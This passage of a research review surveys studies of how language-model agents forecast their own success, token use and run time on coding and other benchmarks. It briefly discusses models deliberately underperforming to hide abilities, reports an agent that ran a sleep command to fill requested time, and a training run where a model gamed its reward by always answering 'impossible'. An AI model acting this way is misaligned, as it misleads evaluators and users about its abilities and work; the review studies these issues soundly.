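A stopping rule needs an estimate of how likely the work is to be correct, either as it stands or once it is finished. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model for a percentage. Researchers have done this before, during and after the work, mostly on programming tasks, where tests show whether the work is correct. The stated percentages are usually too high, and how well they separate successes from failures varies a lot between models and kinds of task.

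### Before the work begins

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed the model a task, told it not to solve the task, warned that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences, and asked for its percentage chance of success. In a separate call, the model wrote the code, which they checked with the benchmark's tests.

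A reasoning model can work out a whole solution in hidden text before it replies, and its forecast then comes after the attempt. To prevent this, the researchers set the reasoning budget of these models to zero. The experiment therefore tested them in a weaker form than most people use.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they could solve. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend with capability on either measure. Most of the Claude models were still worse at identifying solvable tasks than several of the Llama and GPT models, so their improvement started from a low level. The study predates the models released in 2026, so it doesn't show whether the trend continued.

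### When failure has a price

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract described a BigCodeBench task, paid 1 dollar for a correct solution and charged 1 dollar for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. If it accepted, it had one try and then saw the result and its running profit. The model could still see all of this when it considered later contracts, and the researchers instructed it to treat any contract it had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence.

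The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks once, replacing a few tasks for two models released later. At each position, half of the contracts were therefore solvable, and a model could learn nothing about the next task from earlier results except that overall rate. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 0.50 dollars per contract. The researchers left out tasks that only some models could solve, which probably made the solvable ones easier to identify than in an ordinary mix.

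Experience of failure helped some models but not others. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, with an average forecast above 50%.

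The higher profits came mostly from declining more contracts, since discrimination improved only slightly. A model can earn very different amounts from the same ranking of tasks, depending on where it sets its cutoff for accepting them. Suppose it accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones. Its expected profit is 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.05 dollars per contract. If it raises its cutoff so that it accepts 75% of the solvable contracts and 25% of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit rises to 0.25 dollars per contract, even though its forecasts still rank the tasks in the same order.

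### Were the decisions rational?

A model might state one probability and act on another. To check for this, Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model accepted when its forecast was above a cutoff and declined when it was below. The cutoff could vary with the model's profit so far. They found that such cutoffs accounted for nearly all decisions, and concluded that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities but poor because those probabilities were inflated.

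They also worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cutoff, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining. If *w* is its profit so far, *u* the value it places on a given profit and *p* the cutoff, then

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

Rearranging gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p) / p] · [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

A model with a cutoff of 75% behaves as if losing a dollar were three times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models were risk-averse in this way to some degree, although most were less so once they had lost more than 2 dollars.

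The evidence that the models decide rationally is limited. The researchers required the value function to rise with profit, but the rearranged equation guarantees this for any cutoff between 0 and 1, so the check could not fail. The consistency of the cutoffs is a real finding, but each model wrote its probability and its decision on the same line, which makes the two more likely to agree. Nearly any low cutoff will also fit a model that accepts almost everything.

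The models' apparent risk aversion may partly be a correction for overconfidence. If tasks that a model rates at 80% succeed only half the time, then 80% is the right cutoff for a risk-neutral agent that knows its forecasts are too high. The instructions also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about. A high cutoff may therefore reflect risk aversion, a discount on the stated probability, or compliance with the instructions. Whatever the reason, a modest fall in the forecasts can move many contracts below the cutoff.

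Overconfidence can also work against a model that tries to hide its abilities. To score below its true level on purpose, a model needs to know how many questions it would otherwise get right. Suppose it expects to answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, would actually get 60, and wants a score of 45. It spoils half of its answers at random and scores about 30. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would undershoot their targets by enough that evaluators would have a good chance of noticing.

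### During a long task

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in which an agent must fix a reported issue in a real software repository. Barkan and colleagues ran five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 of its 500 tasks, with a limit of 70 tool calls (commands the agent runs on its machine) per task. After each call, they asked the agent how likely it was to resolve the issue with its remaining calls. After it submitted its work, they asked how likely the work was to be correct. The experiment could include reasoning, which four of the ten configurations used, because no agent could complete such a task in its hidden reasoning alone.

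As the agents worked through each task, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the agents became familiar with the task. Only four of the ten models showed significantly better discrimination after submission than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and in some cases did worse.

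The Sonnet models' discrimination first rose and then fell below its starting point. Their forecasts rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, which opened a gap between successes and failures. Forecasts on the tasks they would fail rose more slowly but kept rising until the gap closed. Several of these models recovered much of the lost discrimination when the researchers asked them to assess the submitted work, so they still had the information at the end.

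In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt each of 100 tasks and had other agents, built on the same model, forecast its chance of success. The forecasting agents could read files but could not run code or change anything. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which a correct change averages 107 lines across about four files.

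The first forecaster saw only the task and the original repository. The next ones saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the recorded attempt, a form of prefix replay. Another reviewed the finished patch, and the last reviewed the same patch with instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Each cell in the table gives the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Forecast made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
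|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of it | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| On the finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| On the finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

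Of the 18 averages, 17 are too high, and Claude's forecast three quarters of the way through is 10 points too low. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The best scores from forecasts made before or after the attempt were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, so past records would have predicted success better than the agents' judgment of the individual task.

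The columns also show miscalibration in how the average forecast changes over a run. As Zhou and colleagues point out, an accurate forecast has no predictable drift, and its average over a fixed set of tasks should match the success rate at every stage. Claude's average fell from 64% to 17%, then returned to 61% once the patch was complete. The falls were also not a useful warning of failure. Claude's forecasts fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and by 38 points on those it failed, a weak relation in the wrong direction (correlation −0.20). An agent that quit whenever its forecast had dropped sharply would have abandoned successful runs at least as readily as failing ones.

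The wording of the prompts may explain part of the drift. The forecasters that read a partial attempt were instructed to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which almost any unfinished work contains. The forecaster that read the finished patch saw a tidy result and none of the difficulty in producing it.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

The instruction to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by 12 to 15 points in the table. One patch that failed was a one-line fix for OpenLibrary, an online book catalog. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would drop the new field from the output and gave it 25%.

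A prompt can lower overconfidence by making a reviewer more pessimistic about every patch, without helping it tell good patches from bad. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far forecasts fell on correct and incorrect patches. GPT's forecasts fell 11 points on correct patches and 12 on incorrect ones, so the prompt mainly made it more pessimistic. Gemini's fell 5 and 18 points respectively, and Claude's fell 8 and 16. The larger falls on incorrect patches suggest that these two models found real faults, but with only 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

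Platt scaling fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. It reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the new prompt, which has the reviewer look for bugs. However, rating every patch at 35% would give about the same calibration error as Platt scaling, and the correction didn't make GPT's reviews any better at picking out the good patches. The search for bugs cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary reviews.

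One suspected cause of the overconfidence is self-preference, the tendency of language models to rate their own output above that of others. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having GPT and Gemini each review patches from both models on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT's patches were correct more often in the main experiment. The test was small and left out Claude, but overconfidence appeared in every pairing, even when a model reviewed the other's work, so self-preference is unlikely to be the main cause.

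### Ratings of effort and ability

A model can give other self-assessments besides a percentage of confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) took six from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate their situations. Three concern competence: how much effort the task took, how able the model was to do it and how well the model understood it. The other three concern feeling: how pleasant the task was, how it affected the model's self-esteem and how relevant it was to the model's goals. Twelve models answered questions from 38 kinds of task, including mathematics, coding, translation and moral judgment, then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on each scale.

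The researchers treated the ratings as possible predictors of errors, without assuming that they described anything inside the model. For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted errors better than ratings of confidence did. On the harder half of the tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) for the three commercial models and 8.9 points for the nine open ones. Choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results slightly exaggerates their advantage, but effort came out ahead too regularly for this to explain the whole gap. The ratings of feeling added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

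Models' ratings of effort were the most useful predictors of success on tasks that required reasoning. For recalling facts, ratings of ability and confidence were better, presumably because a model can fail to retrieve a fact without any sign of strain. Effort ratings kept most of their predictive value when the researchers controlled for the length of the question and answer, and competence ratings in general kept most of theirs when the researchers controlled for an outside rating of difficulty. This suggests that the ratings reflect more than long answers or obviously hard questions. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks.

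A simple average of the ratings predicted errors worse than confidence alone, but a model trained on past results to combine all seven ratings beat confidence on the hard tasks by 0.107 in AUROC for the commercial models and 0.169 for the open ones. The ratings are scores, such as 3 out of 10 for effort, rather than probabilities, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to rescale them before measuring calibration. After rescaling, effort was the least optimistic rating.

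The researchers also asked for the assessments before the answer and let the models decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it answered. This rose to 35.2% when it first considered its confidence, 39.4% when it considered its effort, and 41.5% when it considered confidence, effort and ability. These percentages could rise just because a model declined more often, but a measure that also counts needlessly declined questions improved too, from 0.323 with no reflection to 0.594 with reflection on effort.

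Other models benefited less. For Llama 3.3, reflecting on effort led to slightly worse decisions than no reflection. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly ever declined usefully under any instruction, although its ratings helped predict which answers would be wrong. In the contract experiment, by contrast, decisions closely followed the stated probabilities. The prompt in that experiment set a penalty for failure and asked for the probability and the decision together, and either difference could explain why the forecasts had more influence.

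In all these experiments, "effort" means the strain that a model reports on a task. Errors are more likely when the rating is high, but the rating doesn't show whether using more tokens would correct them.

### Are later forecasts better than earlier ones?

In principle, a forecaster that has read the question and the finished answer should do at least as well on average as one that has read only the question, because an ideal forecaster could ignore the answer if it didn't help. In the most direct test of this, *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two models for their percentage chance of success before and after they answered 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

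| Model and task | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

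The later forecast discriminated better in five of the six rows, though most of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain was Claude's on mathematics, where discrimination rose from chance level to fairly good. On logic puzzles, Claude's forecasts got worse on both measures, and Kale suggests that writing out a long argument can create false certainty. The study limited each output to 450 tokens, which is short for a worked solution. If the limit cut off some answers, part of the later forecast's advantage may come from detecting unfinished answers.

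Forecasting after answering, rather than before, helped more on unfamiliar facts than on well-known trivia. Translating the questions into Marathi, a language of western India, changed the calibration error by at most about 0.05. On 201 new questions about local events in the region, the error fell from 0.421 before answering to 0.287 afterwards for GPT, and from 0.378 to 0.255 for Claude. But seeing the answer did not expose most made-up facts. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, the average forecast for those that contained made-up facts was 84% before answering and 76% afterwards.

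The evidence from coding agents is less favorable to waiting until after the attempt to make a forecast. In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, forecasts made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures better than reviews of the finished patch did for all three models, but the differences were small and the intervals wide (for GPT, 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after). They attribute the difference to coherent patches drawing attention away from the difficulty of the task. For a change to the web browser qutebrowser, the early forecaster pointed out that the agent could not look up a setting it needed, and gave a 45% chance of success. The reviewer saw sensible-looking code and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

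Barkan and colleagues found that some models' forecasts improved on their long tasks and others' got worse. They also cite two earlier studies of question answering in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. In one study of coding agents, Claude Sonnet models judged their own progress, and their forecasts rose as they worked. In the other, a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.5 judged a recording of the work under a more critical prompt, and its forecasts fell steeply. The two studies also used different models and benchmarks, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of the opposite trends.

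Waiting for more information does not always improve a forecast. It tends to help when the answer is short enough to check quickly, but it can make the forecast worse when the result is long and looks competent. For an agent deciding whether to begin a task, forecasting in advance also has the advantage of using almost no compute.

### From a forecast of success to a forecast of gain

The contract experiment comes closest to measuring a gain, because declining a contract is worth exactly zero. A model that overestimates its chance of success therefore also overestimates the benefit of accepting. But the models chose only whether to start, and no contract offered a second try, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from further effort.

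None of the studies collected forecasts of both the stop-now value and the continue value at the same point. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent after each tool call how likely it was to succeed with the calls it had left, which is a forecast of the continue value. The question after submission was about the stop-now value, but by then the agent could no longer continue. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a way to train an agent's step-by-step estimates on the eventual outcome of the run. This may make the estimates more accurate, but they would still be forecasts of the continue value alone.

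The difference between an earlier forecast and a later one does not measure the gain from the work done in between. In the experiment of Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's average forecast rose by 44 points between the 75% mark and the finished patch. Both forecasts were about whether the finished patch would pass, and 27% of the patches did. The rise does not show how many patches would have passed at the 75% mark, so it does not show the gain from the last quarter of the work.

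The design with tool calls would need only modest changes to measure the gain from further effort. At each checkpoint, the researchers could also ask for the chance that the repository would pass if the agent submitted it immediately. They could then run the hidden tests on a copy of the repository and let the original run finish. Early checkpoints would tell them little, since unfinished code almost always fails and nearly any forecaster would predict a gain. Checkpoints after the first complete patch would be more informative, because further work could break a patch that would have passed.

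## Forecasts of remaining cost and of failure

An agent that forecasts its gain perfectly can still stop at the wrong time if it misjudges how many tokens it will use. Suppose another attempt at the patch would raise the expected score by 0.05, and the user sets a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. An agent that expects to use 4,000 tokens continues, because the expected penalty of 0.04 is less than the gain. If the attempt takes 8,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.08 and the net loss is 0.03.

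The expected cost also depends on the chance of failure. Let *p* be the chance that the run succeeds, *A* the expected remaining cost if it does and *B* the expected remaining cost if it fails. The expected cost of going on is then

pA + (1 − p)B.

Consider a run with a 50% chance of success that needs another 1,000 tokens if it succeeds and uses another 2,500 before hitting a limit if it fails. On average, it will use another 1,750 tokens. An agent that counts only the tokens needed to succeed underestimates this by 750. Recognizing a failing run early reduces the tokens spent on failure, because the agent can stop before the limit.

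### Replaying a recorded run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, used prefix replay to test both kinds of forecast. They let an agent work on a task with no budget limit and recorded each turn and its cost. Then, for every turn except the last, they showed the same model the run up to that point, a summary of spending so far, and a budget. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound on the remaining cost, or answer "impossible" if it judged that the run could no longer succeed within the budget. They asked for forecasts only in the replay because forecasting uses tokens, and doing it during the original run would have mixed its cost with that of the task.

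Three of the four test environments had token budgets. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Search-R1, it answers questions by searching documents, and in SWE-bench, it repairs software. The fourth, Warehouse, simulates running an electronics business for several months, with limits on time, storage and spending. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all with reasoning turned off or set low. Each model made 128 runs per environment, except on SWE-bench, where it made 64.

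Lin and colleagues scored the forecasts in three ways:

- **Feasibility.** They computed an F1 score for "feasible" forecasts and another for "impossible" ones, and averaged the two. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of such forecasts that are right) and recall (the share of such cases that the forecasts catch).
- **Failure detection.** This is the F1 score for "impossible" forecasts alone.
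- **Interval quality.** On runs that succeeded, an interval from *L* to *H* that contains the true remaining cost *R* scores 1 − (H − L)/R, or zero if that is negative. An interval that misses *R* scores zero, and so does "impossible". With 1,000 tokens left to spend, an interval of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6 and one of 500 to 900 scores nothing.

On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most tasks (71.9%), Gemini was best at judging feasibility, and GPT's intervals contained the true cost most often (44.3% of the time).

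Skill at the tasks was only loosely related to skill at forecasting. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they describe it in one place as between task success and interval hits, and in another as between task success and feasibility forecasts. In their published results, the correlation between success and interval hits is 0.44 across the 15 combinations of model and environment that have a success rate (Warehouse has none). Without Qwen3, the weakest model, it is −0.06, so among the four stronger models, the better agents were no better at forecasting their costs.

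In all 20 combinations, the intervals that missed were more often too low than too high. This count appears to include runs that later failed. The question in the prompt was how many more tokens the agent needed to finish, which corresponds to *A*, but the token use recorded for a failed run corresponds to *B*. Some of the apparent optimism may therefore come from comparing two different quantities.

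In Warehouse, where the number of turns is fixed, Lin and colleagues also compared the models' forecasts with a simple extrapolation: the average amount used or spent per turn so far, multiplied by the number of turns left. The models usually did better than the extrapolation on storage use, especially early in a run. The extrapolation often did as well as the models on spending.

### Late recognition of failure

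On runs that failed, the models still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Barkan and colleagues similarly found that several models' stated probabilities of success kept rising on SWE-bench tasks that the agents would fail.

The forecasts did not reliably improve when the models had more evidence of progress. Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban rose from 40.0% for first-turn forecasts to 61.9% over all turns, but Qwen3's score on SWE-bench fell from 47.6% to 35.1%.

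In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than 0.5 million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Hard tasks take more work, so not all of the extra tokens were wasted, but Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognize an unsolvable task and stop.

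### Stopping at the first alarm

Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended at its first "impossible" forecast. The table shows what share of the tokens in failed runs this rule would have saved. The last row gives the number of "impossible" forecasts on runs that succeeded.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
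| GPT-5.2 Instant | 19.5% | 0% | 30.5% | 90.9% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.1% | 3.5% | 10.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 0% | 27.9% | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 0% | 48.0% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0% | 19.4% | 12.8% | 85.4% | 38.8% |
| *False alarms, all models* | *0* | *2* | *15* | *545* | *562* |

Lin and colleagues report a loss of 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points in overall success. The savings do not include the tokens the forecasts would use.

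The stopping rule can produce large savings despite the late recognition of failure because it acts on a single alarm. It stops a run even if most of the forecasts for that run are "feasible". GPT gave at least one alarm on all 64 failed Warehouse runs, although its failure-detection score there was only 56.9%.

Acting on a single alarm also means that one false alarm can end a run that would have succeeded. If each of ten forecasts had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the rule would end 40% of such runs. The reported loss is much smaller, which suggests that the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs.

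The published false-alarm rates (2.2% to 6.6%) are probably too low. They are supposed to cover only successful runs, but the denominators appear to include failed ones. In Warehouse, 128 runs with ten forecasts each make 1,280 forecasts. Only half of the runs count as successes, so the denominator should be 640, but it is 1,280 for four of the models and 1,279 for GPT. Using 640 would raise GPT's false-alarm rate there from 13.8% to 27.5%.

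Warehouse is also the least natural of the four tests. The agent tries to make as much money as it can, so the task itself does not define success or failure. Lin and colleagues defined success afterwards by pairing each recorded run with a cash target and three budgets, which they chose so that half of the runs would meet them. An "impossible" forecast in Warehouse is therefore about a target that the agent was not trying to reach. The SWE-bench result is more relevant to real use, because the rule saved up to half of the wasted tokens with no false alarms, but it is based on only 5 to 12 stopped runs per model.

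Prefix replay does not change the recorded run, so it can show whether the model predicted that run's failure, but not what would have happened after a different decision. For example, an agent that gave up halfway could have used its remaining tokens on a fresh attempt, and replay does not measure how often that attempt would succeed. Each forecast is also tested against only one recorded ending, which makes the test noisy, as it is when a forecast gain is tested against a single comparison.

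An "impossible" forecast concerns only the continue value, as do the forecasts that Barkan and colleagues collected after each tool call. In Sokoban, an unfinished puzzle earns nothing, so "impossible" amounts to a forecast of no gain, but a coding agent may already have a working patch. The Sokoban prompt also asked whether "you" could finish, while the SWE-bench prompt asked about "the coding agent".

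### Training a model to forecast its costs

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on an easier version of Sokoban with one box and a smaller grid. The test set contained equal numbers of possible and impossible cases. Before training, the model classified 25.5% correctly, which is worse than guessing. After supervised fine-tuning on 794 labelled examples, it classified about 90% correctly. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only the right format. The below-chance score does suggest a problem with the format, but the training examples could also have taught the model which cases were impossible.

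Accurate intervals were harder to learn. Training on intervals within 10% of the true cost on either side produced forecasts that contained the true cost about a quarter of the time. Training on intervals extending 1,000 tokens on either side raised this to about 90% or more, but the midpoints were typically off by 170% or more. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards good forecasts without showing the model the right answer, gave the best compromise. The resulting intervals contained the true cost 47% of the time, with a median midpoint error of 28%.

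The 47% comes from one training recipe on Sokoban and is not a general ceiling. The same kind of training reached 57% on Search-R1 and 78% on spending in Warehouse, but it failed on SWE-bench, where no interval contained the true cost. Models trained in one environment and tested in another earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned where they trained.

Reinforcement learning without the earlier fine-tuning collapsed. In two of the three runs, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. Each correct "impossible" received a reward of 0.2, so the average reward on the balanced test set was 0.1, about five times the untrained model's.

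### Forecasting tokens before the work begins

Predicting total token use before a task begins would let a user decide whether to start it. Bai and colleagues had each of their eight models forecast its token use on the SWE-bench tasks. They let the model inspect the repository and run commands, but told it to estimate the tokens each stage of the work would take and not to attempt the fix. They collected three forecasts per task and compared them with actual use, averaged over four runs.

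The forecasts were mostly too low. Their highest correlation with actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of output tokens (those the model writes). At that correlation, a straight-line fit to the forecasts accounts for about 15% of the variation in actual use. Forecasts of input tokens (those the model reads) were usually worse and fell further below actual use. Their highest correlation was 0.38, for Kimi-K2.

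The way agents accumulate input may explain part of the difference. At each round, the model receives the whole conversation again. If every round adds *a* tokens to it, the total input over *n* rounds is

a(1 + 2 + … + n) = a·n(n + 1)/2.

An agent that expects 20 rounds and takes 40 will underestimate its output tokens by a factor of 2 and its input tokens by a factor of 3.9, even if it correctly predicts the length of each round.

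Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Across four runs of a task, the highest token count was about twice the lowest on average, and up to 30 times the lowest in extreme cases. Accuracy rose modestly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest and then leveled off, so a forecast of high token use is no reason to expect a high score.

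Forecasting can also use more resources than it saves. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as much on forecasting as on the task. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as much on forecasting as on the task, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as much.

### Right on average, uninformative about the run

Time matters as well as tokens when someone is waiting for a result. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents how many minutes a task would take and timed them on it in a separate run with no time limit. To analyze the forecasts, they fitted the line

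log F = α + β log T,

where *F* is the forecast and *T* the actual run time. The slope β shows how strongly the forecasts respond to the length of the run. At β = 1, runs that take twice as long get forecasts twice as high. At β = 0, every run gets the same forecast on average. Forecasts that are always three times too high also have a slope of 1, so the slope has to be read together with the average error.

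A preliminary study shows why both the average and the slope are necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and forecast at the start of each run how long it would take. Its forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs 85, but the slope of log forecast against log run time was only 0.24, so a run 16 times as long as another got a forecast only about twice as high (16^0.24 ≈ 1.9). GPT-5.5 gave similarly flat forecasts, averaging 72 minutes, but its runs averaged 17.5. Both models guessed about an hour and a half for most tasks, and Opus's average forecast was close because its runs happened to take about that long.

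The slope can be low even when no better forecast was possible. If *F* is the best available forecast on the log scale, its errors are uncorrelated with it, so the slope equals the variance of log F divided by the variance of log T. This ratio is the predictable share of the variation in run time. When much of the variation comes from chance events during the run, even an ideal forecaster has a slope well below 1. Whatever the reason for the low slope, a nearly constant forecast gives a user little information about how long a particular run will take.

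The main study covered 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects. It tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The last two rows of the table come from another experiment, in which the agents had to work for a requested length of time.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
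| Median run time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Share of forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Average ratio of forecast to run time (geometric mean) | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical error factor, in either direction | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Log-log slope | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in run time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

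These slopes are close to 1, perhaps because the tasks were so varied. Predicting that a research project will take longer than an exam question is easier than ranking two programs by how long they will take to rebuild. The models were also newer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the models. Even with slopes near 1, individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.

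The agents overestimated their run time, whereas those in the two token studies underestimated their token use. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier post on the AgentTime project, notes the conflict with *BAGEN* and suggests that models underestimate how fast they generate text. That could reconcile the results. Suppose an agent expects to write 20,000 tokens at 20 per second, which would take about 17 minutes, but writes 40,000 at 80 per second. It finishes in about 8 minutes, half the time it forecast, despite writing twice as many tokens as it forecast. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same runs, and the studies used different models and tasks.

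An agent with these errors would continue too often if it were penalized for tokens used and stop too early if it were penalized for minutes spent, even if it forecast the gain perfectly.

### Recalling and controlling run time

Agents estimate how long a finished run took much better than how long a future one will take, mainly because the record contains clues about time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long they had taken on 23 tasks. With the full session transcript, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit clues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for the other two. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions.

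To test whether the models could control their run time, the researchers told them to work for a set time, and ran each task with three different durations. Astra followed the instruction most closely, although its forecasts of its own run time were no better than Fable's. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to require, running over on short requests and stopping early on long ones. When the researchers swapped the software that Fable and Astra ran in, the gap between them barely changed.

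A model can use all its time without working productively. The researchers could classify 158 of Astra's runs. In 74 of these, Astra spent the end rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up.

The longest working time requested for each task was usually 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same at both for 62% to 64% of tasks and higher at the longest for 23% to 25%. These were separate runs, so some of the differences in score are due to chance. The agents didn't forecast the improvement either, though it was large on some tasks. On one desktop-computing task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

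## Tests that compare stopping with continuing

Measuring a realised gain requires two scores from the same point in a run, one for stopping and one for continuing. An ordinary run gives only one of them. If the coding agent submits its patch, for example, researchers can't tell what another hour of work would have added. They can get both scores by copying the run at that point, making one copy answer immediately and letting the other continue. Few researchers have also asked the model what score it expected from each copy.

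### Why ordinary logs mislead

Suppose an agent finishes 100 patches. It submits 60 at once and works further on the other 40, which improve by 0.10 on average. The log doesn't show how much the 60 submitted patches would have improved with further work. If they would not have improved, the average gain over all 100 patches would be 0.04. If they would have improved by 0.20, the average gain would be 0.16, and the agent chose the wrong patches to work on.

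Comparing long runs with short ones introduces a different error, because models work longer on harder tasks. In one part of *When More Thinking Hurts*, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1-32B attempted 560 problems, mostly from competitions, with no set length for its reasoning.

| Length the model chose | Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens | 89 | 71.9% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 159 | 58.5% |
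| 8,000 to 12,000 | 198 | 51.0% |
| Over 12,000 | 114 | 44.7% |

The table doesn't show whether long reasoning lowers accuracy, because it doesn't include how accurate the model would have been on the last 114 problems if it had stopped at 4,000 tokens. If it would have solved only 20% of them, then the extra reasoning more than doubled its accuracy on those problems, and the table would still be the same.

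### Branching from a shared point

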